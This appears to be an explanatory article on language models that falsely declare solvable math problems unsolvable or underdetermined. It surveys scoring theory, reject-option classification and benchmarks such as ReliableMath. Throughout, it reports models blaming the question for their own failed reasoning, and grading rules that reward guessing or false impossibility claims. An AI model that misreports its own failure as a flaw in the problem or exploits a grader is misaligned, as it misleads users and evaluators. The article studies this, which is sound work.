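# When language models wrongly call a solvable problem unsolvable or underdetermined

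## What a false impossibility claim is and how it differs from honest uncertainty

A false impossibility claim is a statement that a problem is unsolvable, contradictory, underdetermined or unprovable when it is not. Large language models sometimes make such claims about mathematics problems, proofs and puzzles. The error differs from a wrong answer because the model gives no answer, and from an admission of failure because the model makes a false claim about the problem. Researchers have studied the opposite error, answering a question that has no answer, much more closely.

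A simple example of the error involves a problem that gives 2x + 2y = 20 and asks for x + y. Halving the equation gives x + y = 10, but a solver who counts two unknowns and only one equation may well reply that there isn't enough information. Every pair that fits the equation has a sum of 10, even though x and y can each vary, as in x = 3, y = 7 and x = 4, y = 6.

Equations that are too few to determine every unknown can still determine a combination of them. Polya (1945), in *How to Solve It*, a handbook for students and teachers of mathematics, wrote that a condition with fewer equations than unknowns is "insufficient to determine the unknowns", which is right about the unknowns taken together. For linear equations, the exact test of whether a particular quantity is determined is whether adding multiples of the given equations can produce it. For example, an equation that gives the value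 of 2x + 2y determines x + y, which is half of it, but not x alone.

The example problem is solvable, meaning that the data allow exactly one answer to the question asked. If the question were "find x", the problem would be underdetermined, meaning that two or more different answers fit the data. Adding the equation x + y = 12 to the original problem would instead make it contradictory, because the conditions could not all hold together. Adding 3x + 3y = 30 would supply redundant information, which is a stated fact that already follows from the others. A remark that the equation is on page 40 of a textbook would be irrelevant information, also called a distractor, because it doesn't affect the answer.

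Let F be the set of all assignments of values that satisfy every stated condition, and let Q(F) be the set of answers that those assignments give to the question. If Q(F) is empty, the problem is contradictory. If it has one member, the problem is solvable, and if it has two or more, the problem is underdetermined. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025), a test of whether models ask for the right missing fact, similarly defines a problem as underspecified exactly when the stated facts do not let a solver infer the quantity asked for. In its example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and nobody can work out how many remain without the starting number. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) defines the target as known when all feasible assignments give it the same value. Some tasks ask for any object that meets a condition, such as a route through a maze. Having several solutions is not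 a defect in these tasks, and "unsolvable" means that there is none.

Li and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from ambiguous wording, where a sentence has several readings and each yields a solvable problem. Asking the user which reading they meant is not an impossibility claim.

### What would prove each claim

To show that a problem is underdetermined, a solver needs two assignments that fit all the data but give different answers. Suppose the data imply only that x + y = 10. If the question is "find x", the pairs (3, 7) and (4, 6) show that it is underdetermined, as substitution confirms. If the question is "find x + y", no two such pairs exist, so a solver who called it underdetermined would discover the mistake by trying to find them. Pointing to an unknown quantity is not enough, because the answer may not depend on it.

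The two-assignments test gives clear results when a problem's conditions are explicit, and less clear results for ordinary prose. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, warn that a model asked to name missing information may invent gaps. In one of their cases, the question is how much the band Metallica earned from its 2004 tour, and the passage reports that the band's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to that tour. The reference label is "sufficient". A model agreed on one run, but on another it replied "insufficient" because the passage does not separate tour income from other income. The second reply counts as an error, yet the test gives it some support, since $40 million from concerts and $3.1 million from records would also fit the passage. Jain and Garimella place sufficiency on a spectrum from pragmatic inference to strict literal matching. Where a benchmark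 uses prose of this kind, some of its "false" claims will be disputes about how strictly to read the passage.

A claim that a conclusion does not follow from its premises needs a countermodel, which is an assignment of values that makes every premise true and the conclusion false. For example, a dry day with a burst water pipe is a countermodel showing that "it rained" does not follow from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet". One countermodel is enough because, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) puts it, every interpretation that satisfies the premises of a valid deduction also satisfies its conclusion. In propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", every conclusion that follows from its premises has a proof, and a countermodel shows that no proof exists. A countermodel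 can be checked mechanically, and a false one, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has produced, fails the check.

"No solution exists" is usually the hardest claim to support, since it needs an argument that covers every candidate. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, needed such arguments for Game24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. Their program tries every possible expression and labels a set of numbers unsolvable only if no expression gives 24. It calculates with exact fractions because rounding can hide a solution. For example, the solution for 3, 3, 8 and 8 is 8 ÷ (3 − 8/3), but ordinary computer arithmetic evaluates this as 23.99999999999999, so a checker that rounded in this way would falsely claim that 24 is impossible.

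An argument can also rule out every candidate without listing them. For example, four ones can make at most 4, so they cannot make 24. For mazes, Peng and colleagues blocked a junction that every valid route shared and confirmed by search that no route remained. Their evidence that the competition mathematics problems are unsolvable is weaker, because a program can seldom check that such a problem is contradictory. They relied on a language model to judge these problems, and on manual verification for the final test set.

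"I could not solve it" expresses honest uncertainty. It requires no proof that the problem is unsolvable, because it describes the model's own attempts, and the relevant evidence is the record of those attempts. Someone who has tried fifty expressions in Game24 without success can truthfully say they could not solve it. But those fifty failures do not show that no solution exists while thousands of expressions remain untried. Many false impossibility claims plausibly arise when a model concludes from a failed search that no solution exists.

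### Adding facts to a solvable problem

Deductive logic is monotonic, which means that if a conclusion follows from some premises, it still follows when one adds more. A new condition can only remove assignments from F, so the remaining assignments yield a subset of the old answers. If there was one answer before, there is now either the same answer or none.

In the opening example, the redundant equation 3x + 3y = 30 rules out no pairs. The equation x − y = 2 rules out every pair except x = 6, y = 4, whose sum is still 10. The equation x + y = 12 rules out every pair. An extra fact can therefore make a determined problem contradictory, but it can never make it underdetermined. If an experimenter adds a sentence to a solvable problem and a model replies "not enough information", the model is wrong, whatever the sentence contains. A reply of "contradictory" might be right, so the experimenter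 has to check whether the added sentence conflicts with the original problem.

Everyday reasoning is sometimes non-monotonic, meaning that new information can overturn a conclusion. A reader told that a train leaves at nine and takes two hours will conclude that it arrives at eleven, but will withdraw that conclusion on hearing that there were delays that day. The reader had assumed that the train ran on time, and the new sentence cancels that assumption. Monotonicity holds once all the premises are explicit. An experimenter who adds a sentence to a word problem must therefore make sure that it does not undermine any of the reader's unstated assumptions before counting a model's objection as false.

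### Unsolvable and too hard

Peng and colleagues distinguish objective unsolvability, which is a property of the problem, from the limits of the solver's ability. They train models to give one reply for unsolvable problems and another, "beyond my capabilities", for problems they cannot manage. They also treat solvability and difficulty as independent, so all four combinations occur. An unsolvable problem may be easy because its contradiction is obvious, and a solvable one may be far beyond the solver's ability. A problem may also be impossible without the solver being able to show it, and then "I could not solve it" is still true.

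They use "unsolvable" to mean contradictory or without a solution, which excludes problems with missing data. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers those problems under data uncertainty, where a question lacks a unique answer because it is ambiguous or incomplete. It distinguishes this from model uncertainty, where a unique answer exists but the model cannot reach it unaided. The distinction determines whether to ask the user for the missing fact or use a tool.

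Ren and colleagues give a clear example of a false impossibility claim. The problem asks how many ways there are to place 2,500 chess kings on a 100 × 100 board under certain restrictions, and the answer is 2. The model failed to derive it, objected that the quantity "lacks a closed form", and labeled the problem data-uncertain. Even if the objection were true, it would not support that label, because a quantity without a closed form can still have a single definite value. Ren and colleagues also found the opposite confusion. When a word problem omitted a worker's hourly output, models often introduced symbols for the missing quantities and then reported that they lacked the ability to work them out.

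The two conditions also seem to need different detectors. The usual way to make a model withhold doubtful answers is to estimate how uncertain each answer is and set a threshold. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that, in five fairly small models (2 to 14 billion parameters), separating answerable from unanswerable questions takes a different signal. If that holds for larger systems, a model could be well calibrated about its own mistakes and still be poor at judging whether a problem has an answer.

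Much of the evidence concerns reasoning models, which are language models that use extra computation on each question to write out long reasoning before they answer. Developers train them to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, often on mathematics and code problems where a program can check the result.

Ren and colleagues suspect that this training leads a model to treat every problem as solvable, so that when it fails it finds fault with the question. They compared two versions of Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On reasoning tasks, the version trained for long reasoning was slightly more accurate (80.0% against 78.9%), but it scored 0.0% for recognising its own limits, against 84.8% for the other version. It correctly labelled practically none of its failures as its own. This score doesn't distinguish between criticising the question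 and simply giving a wrong answer, and the two versions scored similarly for recognising faulty questions (68.1% against 70.4%). The individual cases that Ren and colleagues read fit their suspicion, but these totals do not establish it.

### Counting false claims

Two facts about each reply are enough for a basic count: whether the problem was solvable, and whether the model declared it unsolvable.

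| | Model declares the problem unsolvable | Model does not |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable problem | a: false impossibility claim | b: right answer, wrong answer or "I don't know" |
| Unsolvable problem | c: true impossibility claim | d: an answer, or "I don't know" |

Three rates follow from the four counts.

False-claim rate = a / (a + b), the share of solvable problems that the model declares unsolvable.

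Detection rate = c / (c + d), the share of unsolvable problems that the model declares unsolvable.

Precision of impossibility claims = c / (a + c), the share of the model's impossibility claims that are true.

A detection rate means little alone, because a model that calls every problem unsolvable scores 100% on detection but also has a false-claim rate of 100%. Published scores do not always use these denominators. Ren and colleagues, for example, divide the number of wrong "data uncertain" verdicts by the number of answerable questions the model failed, not by the number of all answerable questions. Their figure is therefore the share of failures that are wrong "data uncertain" verdicts, and a strong model with few failures can do badly on it while rarely making a false claim.

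The first column of the table needs care because a model can answer "cannot solve" without claiming that the problem is impossible. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid problem and a version with one detail changed to make it physically impossible. The models had to label each reply "solved" or "cannot solve". The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 14 of the valid problems and 10 of the impossible ones. If these rejections are counted as impossibility claims, the model has a false-claim rate of 47%, a detection rate of 33% and a precision of 42%. But in all 24 it cited only the difficulty of doing the calculation by hand, so by its stated reasons it never claimed that a problem was impossible. The other 13 models named the planted flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections.

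Benchmarks that measure abstention in general, meaning any reply that withholds an answer, do not separate false impossibility claims from honest uncertainty. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets, counts a reply as abstention if it expresses a lack of knowledge, states uncertainty or points out that part of the question is unanswerable. A second language model reads each reply and returns only "yes" or "no". Suppose a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog and provides the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. "I don't know" and "you have not told me the weight" earn the same credit, although only the second identifies what is missing. The problem is worse when the question is solvable, because "I don't know" and the false claim "this cannot be determined" both count as unneeded abstentions, so the rate of false claims cannot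 be calculated from the totals.

In *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), a multilingual study of mathematical problems, a judging model labels a failed attempt at an answer "solved" because the solver treated the problem as solvable. It uses the label "unsolvable" for replies that call the problem impossible or contradictory, or say that it gives too little information. Failed attempts are therefore not counted as impossibility claims. However, a solver still gets full credit for calling an underdetermined problem contradictory. The "unsolvable" label also covers replies that the problem "cannot be answered", which could mean either that the problem is unsolvable or only that the solver could not solve it.

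Asking models to give a reason when they abstain appears to have little effect on how often they abstain or how accurate they are. Ren and colleagues compared a prompt that allowed only a generic "I don't know" with one that required the model to specify whether the question or its own ability was at fault. The two models they examined, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and GPT-5 mini, abstained about equally often under both prompts on GAIA, a set of questions that normally require web search. Accuracy across the wider benchmark was also similar.

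## What theory predicts: grading rules, thresholds and base rates

Reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded replies more frequent, so a scoring rule can teach a model to make false impossibility claims even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a model can either attempt a problem or declare it unsolvable. Let u be the model's probability that the problem is unsolvable, and s its chance of finding the right answer if the problem is solvable. A right answer or a correct declaration that the problem is unsolvable earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and a false impossibility claim loses p points.

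An attempt can succeed only if the problem is solvable, so its expected score is (1 − u)s. A declaration earns 1 with probability u and loses p with probability 1 − u, so its expected score is u − (1 − u)p. Declaring therefore pays when

u − (1 − u)p > (1 − u)s,

which rearranges to

u / (1 − u) > s + p.

The left side is the odds that the problem is unsolvable. In terms of the probability u, the model gains by declaring the problem unsolvable when u exceeds (s + p) / (1 + s + p). For example, if s = 0.2 and there is no penalty, the threshold is 0.2 / 1.2, or about 0.17. The table gives the threshold for three levels of ability and three penalties.

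| Chance of solving the problem if it is solvable | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| s = 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| s = 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

Peng and colleagues derive the same threshold to justify the penalty of 0.5 in their training reward. In their example, the penalty raises the threshold from 0.09 to 0.375 for a model that solves 10% of solvable problems.

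When the threshold is low, the best-scoring policy includes many false claims. Suppose a model with s = 0.2 faces six problems, each with a one-in-six chance of being unsolvable. Attempting them all earns 1 point on average, because the model solves one of the five solvable problems. Declaring them all unsolvable also earns 1 point on average, although five of the six claims are false. A grader who wants at least 90% of claims to be true even in borderline cases needs s + p to be at least 9, which for a weak solver means a penalty of about 9.

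### Hard problems and failed searches

The value of s depends on both the model and the problem, and even a strong model has a low s on a hard enough problem. If the penalty is small, the theory therefore predicts more false claims from weaker models, and more on harder problems for any one model. A large penalty nearly removes these differences. As s goes from 0.02 to 0.9, the threshold rises from 0.02 to 0.47 without a penalty, but only from 0.75 to 0.80 when p = 3.

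One of Peng and colleagues' results fits this prediction but does not confirm it. Before they trained it, the small model Qwen3-1.7B solved none of the easy mazes but correctly flagged 85.6% of the blocked ones. They do not report how many open mazes it also called blocked, so the high detection rate could come from skill or from a habit of calling mazes unsolvable. Their summary score, the average of accuracy on solvable problems and the detection rate, does not distinguish the two either, because a program that always printed "unsolvable" would score 50%. That is more than the larger Qwen3-4B scored before their training (41.1%), and not far below OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at its low reasoning setting (56.2%).

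Failed attempts also change u. Suppose a model starts with u = 0.1, searches for a solution and finds none. By Bayes' rule, its probability that the problem is unsolvable should become u / (u + (1 − u)(1 − s)). This is 0.53 for a strong solver with s = 0.9, which would probably have found a solution if there were one, but only 0.12 for a weak solver with s = 0.2.

The weak solver has little information about the problem, but it may still gain by declaring it unsolvable. If it has no approaches left to try, another attempt has a close to zero chance of success. Without a penalty, the threshold is then also close to zero, and a probability of 0.12 exceeds it. A penalty of 0.5 raises the threshold to one third, so only the strong solver still gains by declaring the problem unsolvable.

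A grader can also discourage the false claim by giving credit for honest uncertainty. If "I could not solve it" earns k points, it has a higher expected score than a declaration whenever u is below (k + p) / (1 + p). Even with no penalty, the weak solver in the example does better by admitting failure when k = 0.2, since 0.12 is less than 0.2. If k is 0, admitting failure scores worse than an attempt with any chance of success. If k is too large, the model gains by giving up on problems it could have solved. Peng and colleagues try to avoid this by rewarding "beyond my capabilities" only when the model's accuracy on its sampled replies falls below a target.

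### Grading that gives no credit for abstention

Ordinary benchmarks create the opposite incentive. Most consist of problems that have answers, and a reply that calls a problem unsolvable scores zero. If a correct declaration is worth d points instead of 1, the condition for declaring becomes u / (1 − u) > (s + p) / d. As d approaches zero, the model must be closer to certain that a problem is unsolvable before declaring gives the higher expected score. At d = 0, declaring never has a higher expected score than an attempt, however much the model doubts that the problem is solvable.

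Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They call a grader binary if it scores every reply either 1 or 0 and all abstentions 0. The test-taker does not know which reply is correct, but some reply must be, so at least one has a positive probability of earning a point. That reply has a higher expected score than any abstention. The proof makes no assumption about how the model works, so it also applies to models that reason at length or search the web.

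Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks examined in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, an admission of ignorance may score only 3 or 4 because it is unhelpful, while a fair answer with factual errors scores 5 or 6.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the 2026 journal version of their paper, shows that accuracy alone can hide large differences in error rates. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and withheld an answer on the rest. Ranking the two by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors. If each correct answer earned a point and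 each error lost one, o4-mini would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5 mini −5.

Under binary grading, a false claim that a problem is impossible scores no higher than a wrong answer and gives up the chance of a lucky guess. A model trained only with binary grading should therefore guess when it is stuck. Binary grading alone does not explain the pattern that Ren and colleagues suspect, in which a model trained on solvable problems attributes its failures to flaws in the question.

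Scoring wrong answers and false impossibility claims both 0 may still leave a habit of making such claims in place on very hard problems. Peng and colleagues use a common training method that samples a group of twelve replies to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts, there is a 78% chance that all twelve fail. Every reply then scores 0, so none is above or below average and the group provides no training signal. Training on these problems would therefore do little to remove a habit the model picked up elsewhere. A penalty that scored false claims below wrong answers would restore the signal whenever a group contained both.

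Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold. If a model has confidence c in its answer, the expected score for answering is c − (1 − c)t / (1 − t), which is higher than the 0 for "I don't know" exactly when c is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1, 0.75 to 3, and 0.9 to 9.

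Penalizing wrong answers discourages guessing, but it could encourage false impossibility claims if the grader treats them as abstentions. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and a model is 40% confident in its answer. Answering has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4, so the model should withhold the answer. It would then score 0 whether it said "I don't know" or "this problem is underdetermined", so it has no incentive to choose the honest reply over the false one. Counting a false impossibility claim as a wrong answer would fix this, but only if the grader can tell the two replies apart.

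### The reject option

These scoring rules apply an older idea. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the approach to Chow's work in 1957.

In the simplest version, the penalty is 0 for a correct classification, 1 for an error and c for a rejection. If the most likely class has probability m, classifying has an expected penalty of 1 − m, so the system should reject when m is below 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and c = 0.2, where the system should classify an input only if one class has a probability above 0.8. With two classes, c has to be below 0.5 for rejection to be useful, because the more likely class is right at least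 half the time.

Kalai and colleagues' penalty rule is Chow's rejection rule with c = 1 − t. Binary grading sets c = 1, so a rejection incurs the same loss as an error and never lowers the expected loss. The threshold for declaring a problem unsolvable also comes from choosing the reply with the lowest expected loss, but it requires a separate loss for wrongly declaring a problem unsolvable. A rejection incurs the same loss whatever the truth is, whereas "unsolvable" can be right or wrong, so in Chow's terms it acts as an additional class.

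The classical theory does not distinguish between a faulty question and a limited solver. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes "ambiguity rejection", which covers two situations. In one, the input lacks some of the features that determine the outcome, so even a perfect system could not be sure. In the other, the system is too simple to represent the true relationship between the features and the outcome. The system outputs the same reject symbol in both cases, which is enough if it only has to pass difficult cases to a human expert.

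### How base rates change the value of a claim

The precision of impossibility claims depends on how many problems are broken, meaning unsolvable, as well as on the model. If b is the share of broken problems, D the detection rate and F the false-claim rate, then

precision = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F).

Take a model with a detection rate of 60% and a false-claim rate of 5%, and give it 1,000 problems.

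| Share of problems that are broken | True claims | False claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 25 | 92% |
| 10% | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| 2% | 12 | 49 | 20% |

The model behaves the same way in all three rows. When half the problems are broken, a user can usually believe its claims that a problem is broken, but when only 2% are broken, about four out of five of those claims are false. The 2% is an illustration, not an estimate of how often real users pose broken problems. Benchmarks that pair each solvable problem with a broken version fix the share of broken problems at half, and Peng and colleagues' test set is close to that, with 441 unsolvable problems out of 899. Precision measured on such a benchmark will overstate how reliable the same model's claims are wherever broken problems are rarer.

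When broken problems are rare, detecting more of them improves precision much less than making fewer false claims does. In the 2% case, perfect detection would raise precision only from 20% to 29%, because the 49 false claims would remain. To make half the claims true at the original detection rate, the model would have to cut its false-claim rate from 5% to about 1.2%. To reach 90% precision, it would have to cut that rate below 0.14%, or roughly one false claim per 700 solvable problems.

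Base rates also affect what a model learns. In Peng and colleagues' training set, 289 of 637 problems are unsolvable, so a model that could not tell the two kinds apart should put u at 0.45. Their example model, which solves 10% of solvable problems, has a threshold of 0.375 even with the penalty of 0.5. Since 0.45 is above that threshold, the model would still score highest by calling every problem unsolvable. They present the penalty as a safeguard against this outcome, but on these figures it would have to exceed 0.73 to prevent it. A penalty of 0.5 is enough only if the model can already partly tell which problems are unsolvable, or if another reply, such as admitting failure, scores higher.

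A habit learned from such a mixture could do badly elsewhere. Suppose half the training problems are broken, and a model learns to call a problem unsolvable when signs of trouble bring u to 0.41, the threshold for s = 0.2 and p = 0.5. The odds that the problem is broken are then about 0.7. If only 2% of problems are broken in use, the starting odds are 0.02 / 0.98 instead of 1, and the same signs bring the odds to only about 0.014. If the model kept its training threshold, only about 1.4% of its borderline claims would be true.

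### Whether models and training fit the theory

The calculations assume that a model's behavior depends on something like u. The model does not have to compute a number, since training can also link its reply to features that often accompany broken problems, such as a missing quantity or two conflicting conditions. If it does estimate a probability, Chow's rule only requires the estimate to fall on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* gives the example of a 0.8 threshold, where it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Hendrickx and colleagues warn, however, that Chow's rule is not appropriate for confidence scores estimated from data. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on pattern recognition, shows that errors in the probabilities make a single threshold suboptimal and proposes a separate threshold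 for each class.

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, gave models medical cases and multi-step factual questions with varying amounts of the relevant evidence. Before answering, each model had to choose between answering now and seeking more information. The researchers compared the probability it assigned to answering now with how often it answered correctly from the same evidence.

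For three models without special training (Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B), the probability was moderately informative. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, was between 0.69 and 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probability was also miscalibrated. A value of 0.4 did not mean a 40% chance of success, so a fixed threshold works poorly. For Kimi K2.6 on one of the medical datasets, adjusting the scale without changing the ranking cut the average squared error from 0.219 to 0.124.

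This evidence bears on u only indirectly, because the experiment concerns the chance of answering correctly, which is (1 − u)s in the notation above. A value of 0.1 could belong to a problem that is probably broken (u = 0.9, s = 1) or to one that is certainly solvable but very hard (u = 0, s = 0.1). An impossibility claim would probably be true in the first case but certainly false in the second. A model that relied on its overall chance of success would confuse the two and make false impossibility claims on hard problems, even if the scoring rule did not reward them. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* finds that answerability requires a separate signal, which suggests that models can avoid this confusion, at least the fairly small ones tested there.

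When a prompt states the incentives, models respond in roughly the predicted direction. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports tests of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, with stated rules equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. The models withheld more answers as the penalty rose, but still answered far too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered. The questions were factual and all had answers, and the models were choosing whether to abstain, not whether to call a question unsolvable, so the result supports the general idea of a threshold more than the particular one derived here.

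It is even less clear how closely real training rewards resemble this scoring rule. Peng and colleagues' reward fits because they designed it for the purpose. Benchmark scores are not training rewards, although Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimize for them when choosing data and methods. Some developers also train models to use less reasoning, which could favor impossibility claims. If a long attempt loses 0.05 points for its length and has a 4% chance of success, a short false claim with no penalty scores better on average, even when the model assigns a 100% probability to the problem being solvable.

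Developers often also train a second model to predict which replies people prefer, and use its ratings as part of the reward. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that these reward models inherit a preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. That would usually encourage guessing. But "the problem is contradictory" also sounds more confident than "I could not solve it", so the same preference might favor a false claim about the problem over an honest report of failure. This last step is conjecture, because the paper's argument is about invented facts, not claims of impossibility.

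## Benchmarks that pair solvable problems with broken ones

The most direct way to measure how often models make false impossibility claims is to test them on pairs of problems. Researchers take a problem with a known answer, break a copy of it by removing a condition or adding a conflicting one, and give a model both versions. The detection rate is the share of broken copies the model identifies as broken, and the false-claim rate is the share of originals it wrongly calls unsolvable or underdetermined. The two versions share a topic and nearly all their wording, so a model can't do well on both by reacting to an unfamiliar subject or an odd style.

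An early example is *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* (2024), which pairs 150 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, with 150 unreasonable versions. The flaws in the unreasonable versions are undefined variables, illogical scenarios, incorrect assumptions, misinterpreted units and inconsistent conditions. Later benchmarks, including Peng and colleagues' UnsolvableQA, use harder problems.

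### ReliableMath

*ReliableMath* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) started from 313 solvable problems: 113 from the American competitions AIME and AMC, 100 high-school competition problems from MATH, and 100 college-level problems from MinervaMath. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out one to three necessary conditions in each problem. For each condition, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 then wrote one version without it and one that contradicted it, which gave 1,706 rewritten problems. The two models discarded those that still had an answer or that changed more than one condition, which left 1,375. Human experts rejected a fifth of these, leaving 1,102 broken problems, 537 with a missing condition and 565 with a contradiction.

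The checks are necessary because removing a condition can change a problem's answer without breaking the problem. In the guidelines for the experts, for example, a maximum that becomes infinite still counts as an answer unless the question asks for a real number.

The experts relied on the original solution and a model's explanation of the flaw and did not have to solve the problems themselves, so some of the "unsolvable" labels are debatable. In one broken problem, a town has 1,000 residents, but a later line says that "each of the 900 residents" owns a bag of candy. The task is to find how many people own all four listed items. Taken literally, the two numbers conflict. If 900 of the 1,000 residents own candy, the conditions are consistent but allow several answers, including 40 and 41. If the 1,000 is a typo for 900, the answer is 73, as in the original problem. Debatable labels affect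 the detection rate but not the false-claim rate, which depends only on the 313 original problems.

Xue and colleagues tested ten models with a plain prompt and with one that also allowed the answers "unsolvable" or "I don't know". The table shows results for six of the models, in percent.

| Model | Solvable: right answer, plain prompt | Solvable: right answer, permissive prompt | Solvable: "I don't know", permissive prompt | Broken: "unsolvable", permissive prompt |
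|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 73.5 | 0.0 | 54.9 |
| o3-mini | 66.4 | 71.6 | 0.6 | 29.3 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 71.2 | 68.4 | 0.0 | 41.9 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 67.1 | 62.9 | 0.0 | 46.5 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 61.0 | 57.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 46.0 | 0.6 | 33.5 |

The "I don't know" column covers only admissions of ignorance, so its low numbers don't show that these models almost never give up on a solvable problem. Xue and colleagues count a false "unsolvable" as a failure, along with wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 failed on 83 of the 313 solvable problems under the permissive prompt, and any number of those failures could be false "unsolvable" answers.

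The change in accuracy is indirect evidence of whether the permissive prompt caused false claims, since accuracy should fall if models reject problems they would otherwise have solved. It fell most for R1-Distill-14B, by 13 problems, while o3-mini solved 16 more. DeepSeek-R1 lost four problems overall and four on AIME, the hardest set (25 to 21 of 30), but o3-mini gained three there. The prompt therefore did not cause a large net loss of right answers. But accuracy doesn't change when a false claim replaces a wrong answer, so the prompt could still have caused many false claims on problems the models would have got wrong anyway. The theory predicts that most false claims occur on these problems.

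GPT-4o answered "unsolvable" on 33.5% of the broken problems, but a judging model found that its reasoning identified the flaw on only 27.3%. So on at least 6% of the broken problems, it gave the right verdict without finding the flaw. Answering "unsolvable" without finding a flaw may also be one source of false claims about solvable problems.

Xue and colleagues also trained two small models on a mixture in which almost half the problems were broken. After supervised training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B called 22.7% of the broken problems unsolvable, up from 1.4% with the permissive prompt alone. It correctly answered 48.9% of the solvable problems, up from 42.2%, but it also said "I don't know" on 9.6% of them, up from zero. The paper again groups false "unsolvable" verdicts with the other failures and doesn't report them separately.

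### English, French and Greek

The August 2026 study *More Capable, Less Faithful* directly measures false abstentions on the same 313 problems. Its researchers translated ReliableMath into French and Greek with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. They checked 100 problems in each language and judged 97% of the French and 95% of the Greek translations accurate.

The researchers tested four general models (Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-8B) and two Llama models that other developers had adapted to a single language, Llama-Krikri-8B for Greek and French-Alpaca-8B for French. They tested each adapted model only in English and the language it was adapted to. The plain prompt asked for a step-by-step solution. The "aware" prompt asked the model to check whether the problem was solvable with the information provided, and to write "unsolvable" in the answer box if it was not.

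Under the plain prompt, the two Qwen models declared about 25% of the broken problems unsolvable, and the other models did so less often. The Qwen models also abstained on some solvable problems, although the prompt contained no hint that a problem might be broken. They made fewer of these errors in Greek than in English and detected more of the broken problems.

The aware prompt made every model abstain much more often. With this prompt, Gemma and the Qwen models detected broken problems at similar rates in English, French and Greek, but they wrongly abstained on solvable problems more often in French and Greek than in English.

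These results only partly fit the prediction that weaker solvers make more false claims. Qwen3-4B solved 52.1% of the solvable problems in English and 43.5% in Greek, so it should have falsely abstained more often in Greek. It did so under the aware prompt, but not under the plain prompt, where its false-abstention rate was lower in Greek.

The language-adapted models show the trade-off between the two errors most clearly. Under the aware prompt, French-Alpaca abstained most in French and Krikri most in Greek, on both broken and solvable problems. The researchers conclude that adaptation lowers the threshold for abstaining in the target language. A model that had become better at recognizing broken problems would detect more of them without rejecting more solvable ones. French-Alpaca solved 7.7% of the problems in English and 7.4% in French, so a difference in mathematical ability can hardly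 explain why it abstained most in French.

The study shows its false-abstention rates in a chart. The text describes how the rates change but doesn't give figures, so the direction of the trade-off is clearer than its size.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activations whether a problem was solvable. They counted how often the probe's prediction matched the model's written verdict. On broken problems in English, Gemma's match rate rose from 27% under the plain prompt to 76% under the aware one. For Krikri in Greek, it rose from 27% to 56%. The models seem to carry information about solvability that they often do not express without a suitable prompt. The study does not give separate match rates for solvable problems, which would show whether models call a problem unsolvable even when their activations indicate that it is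 solvable.

### Mechanics problems with verified answers

Yang and Wang report exact counts of false rejections, and their 30 pairs of mechanics problems have unusually reliable labels. Two independent numerical methods had to agree on every answer to within one part in a million, and the calculations confirm that the situation in each broken version cannot exist. These checks matter because a benchmark problem labeled solvable may be faulty, and a model that correctly objects to it is then marked wrong. Yang and Wang cite an audit of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam that revised almost half of its items.

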